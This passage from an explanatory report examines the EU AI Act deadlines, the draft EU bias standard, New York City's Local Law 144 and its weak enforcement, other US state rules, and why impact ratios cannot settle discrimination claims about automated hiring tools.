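A welfare office would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private company that screens job applicants would not. The assessment is mostly a forecast, and an office could complete it without measuring any error rates. It is best written after the fairness audit and silent trial, when there are results to include.

### Dates and the missing bias standard

The July amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the main dates:

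| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to find bias (Article 4a) | Already applies |
| Real-world testing outside sandboxes (Articles 60 and 61) | From 2 August 2026 |
| National sandboxes in operation | By 2 August 2027 |
| Main duties for systems listed in Annex III, including Article 27 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
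| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The testing rules apply now, but the section that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until later. A cautious tester would follow Article 60 already because it refers directly to the lists in the annexes, though a provider might argue that it has no practical effect until the classification section applies.

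Another weakness is that a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the main duties unless its design changes significantly later. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

The bias standard, draft prEN 18283, is also unfinished. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. Work on the bias standard began in August 2024 and covers how to assess and treat bias in data, models and whole systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the draft as still under development, while a related standard on quality management has already been published as EN 18286:2026.

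To save time, the European standards bodies decided in 2025 that some AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would go into the next version. The law firm CMS notes that the accelerated drafts include work on bias, and that critics think a smaller drafting group weakens the principle of consensus. Consensus matters more for bias than for most technical subjects, because someone has to judge which differences are unacceptable. DIN's summary mentions bias unwanted by the provider and the deployer, but not bias unwanted by affected people. Until the standard is final, a tester can use the draft as a checklist but can't rely on it for a presumption of compliance.

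### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to help decide whom to hire or promote, including early screening. The law does not cover tools that only search a résumé bank or invite people to apply.

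The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet this requirement: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

An employer with such a tool must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have helped develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. A vendor may arrange one audit for many customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

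The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people in each group, or how often it gives them high scores, and uses these rates to calculate impact ratios. The groups are defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The data normally come from real use of the tool. If there are too few real data, the auditor may use test data and explain where they came from. Employers are not allowed to guess applicants' race or sex from their names or other information, so the summary must state how many people fall into an unknown category.

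DLA Piper describes the notice as informing people of a right to "opt out". DCWP's own guidance requires only that the notice include instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as an adjustment for a disability, so applicants may not have a general right to refuse the tool.

### How well the city enforced it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and how companies published their results. These are potential violations rather than court findings, but a few borderline cases can't explain such a large difference.

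The city relied mainly on complaints, which were hard to make. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool the employer never told them about. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

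Outside researchers were able to list the 32 companies because each had published an audit. The figures therefore leave out employers that published none, and those may include the worst offenders as well as companies the law doesn't cover.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had found. The first two refusals seem the most damaging, because they leave the city dependent on complaints from people who may not know they have grounds to complain.

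Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among the agency's priorities. The firm advises companies to list their hiring tools now. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### Rules in other American states

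Other states put less emphasis on a yearly audit. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibits discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). It leaves employers to decide how to check for discrimination.

Since October 2025, California's civil-rights regulations have treated bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence when someone sues over an automated hiring decision. A company that tests carefully and acts on the results is therefore in a better position than one that didn't test. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its effective date in 2025, so employers there should check the current official text rather than older summaries.

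### What a mandated audit can miss

Employers can decide for themselves that Local Law 144 does not cover them. Suppose a company bases 40% of its decision on an AI score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other criterion. If the company raises the interview's weight to 40% and lowers the work sample's to 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the company may consider itself exempt. The experiment with a biased résumé screener also suggests that recruiters may not follow the stated weights in practice.

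The required calculations are narrow too. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 100,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 1,900, which is enough people to estimate a selection rate to within about two percentage points. The audit may also combine data from several employers and different kinds of job, which can hide bias in individual jobs, as the Stanford hiring study found. The law doesn't require any check of whether the tool selects good workers, and impact ratios don't measure this, since a program that chose applicants by coin toss would have ratios close to 1.

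Local Law 144 does not require employers to do anything about a bad audit result. DCWP notes that other laws prohibit discrimination and may require action, and it refers discrimination complaints to the city's human-rights commission. This division of work is defensible, but the published audit measures something close to discrimination without establishing whether any occurred.

### Why a ratio can't settle a discrimination case

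American and European law both distinguish between treating someone worse because of a protected trait and using a neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage. Impact ratios are useful mainly in the second kind of case, and even there they are only a first step. In the United States, an employer can defend a selection method that disadvantages a group by showing that the job requires it. The employer can still lose if it refused to use an available method that was equally effective and less harmful. In the EU, such a rule must have a legitimate aim and be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

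Suppose a warehouse uses a lifting test that 60% of men and 30% of women pass. The impact ratio is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the test may be lawful if workers have to lift such weights and no test that excludes fewer women would serve the purpose. An office employer with the same test and pass rates would probably lose a discrimination case, because it couldn't show that the job requires such lifting.

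A good ratio doesn't prove that an employer has behaved lawfully either. A tool might select men and women at equal rates overall but reject one woman because her résumé mentions a pregnancy. She could have a strong case even if the audit found no disparity. Paired tests are better at finding this kind of treatment.

Correcting a ratio can also break the law. An employer might raise the share of women selected by giving them a lower cut-off score, but American employment law has banned different cut-offs by race or sex since 1991. A different test that predicts performance equally well and excludes fewer women is usually safer. An auditor should report the measurements and ask a lawyer to assess the justification, instead of writing "no discrimination" beside a ratio above 0.8.

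### What such laws are good for

These weaknesses are reasons to improve the laws rather than abandon them. A rejected applicant normally sees only one decision and can't know how the tool treated thousands of others. A published audit gives that person, journalists and regulators somewhere to start investigating. The Comptroller's staff could find flaws in the companies' audits only because the law required companies to publish those audits.

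A yearly audit also makes employers ask vendors for data they might otherwise never request, and repeating it can reveal changes in the tool. The EU's testing rules require someone to write down the purpose, duration and safeguards before the first case. Amsterdam would have found this useful when it had to decide whether its pilot had succeeded.

New York City could fix the largest gap fairly cheaply by requiring employers who use a hiring tool but consider themselves exempt to file their reasons. It could also ask for results by job type where there are enough applicants. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees, which the yearly tables of selection rates barely cover.
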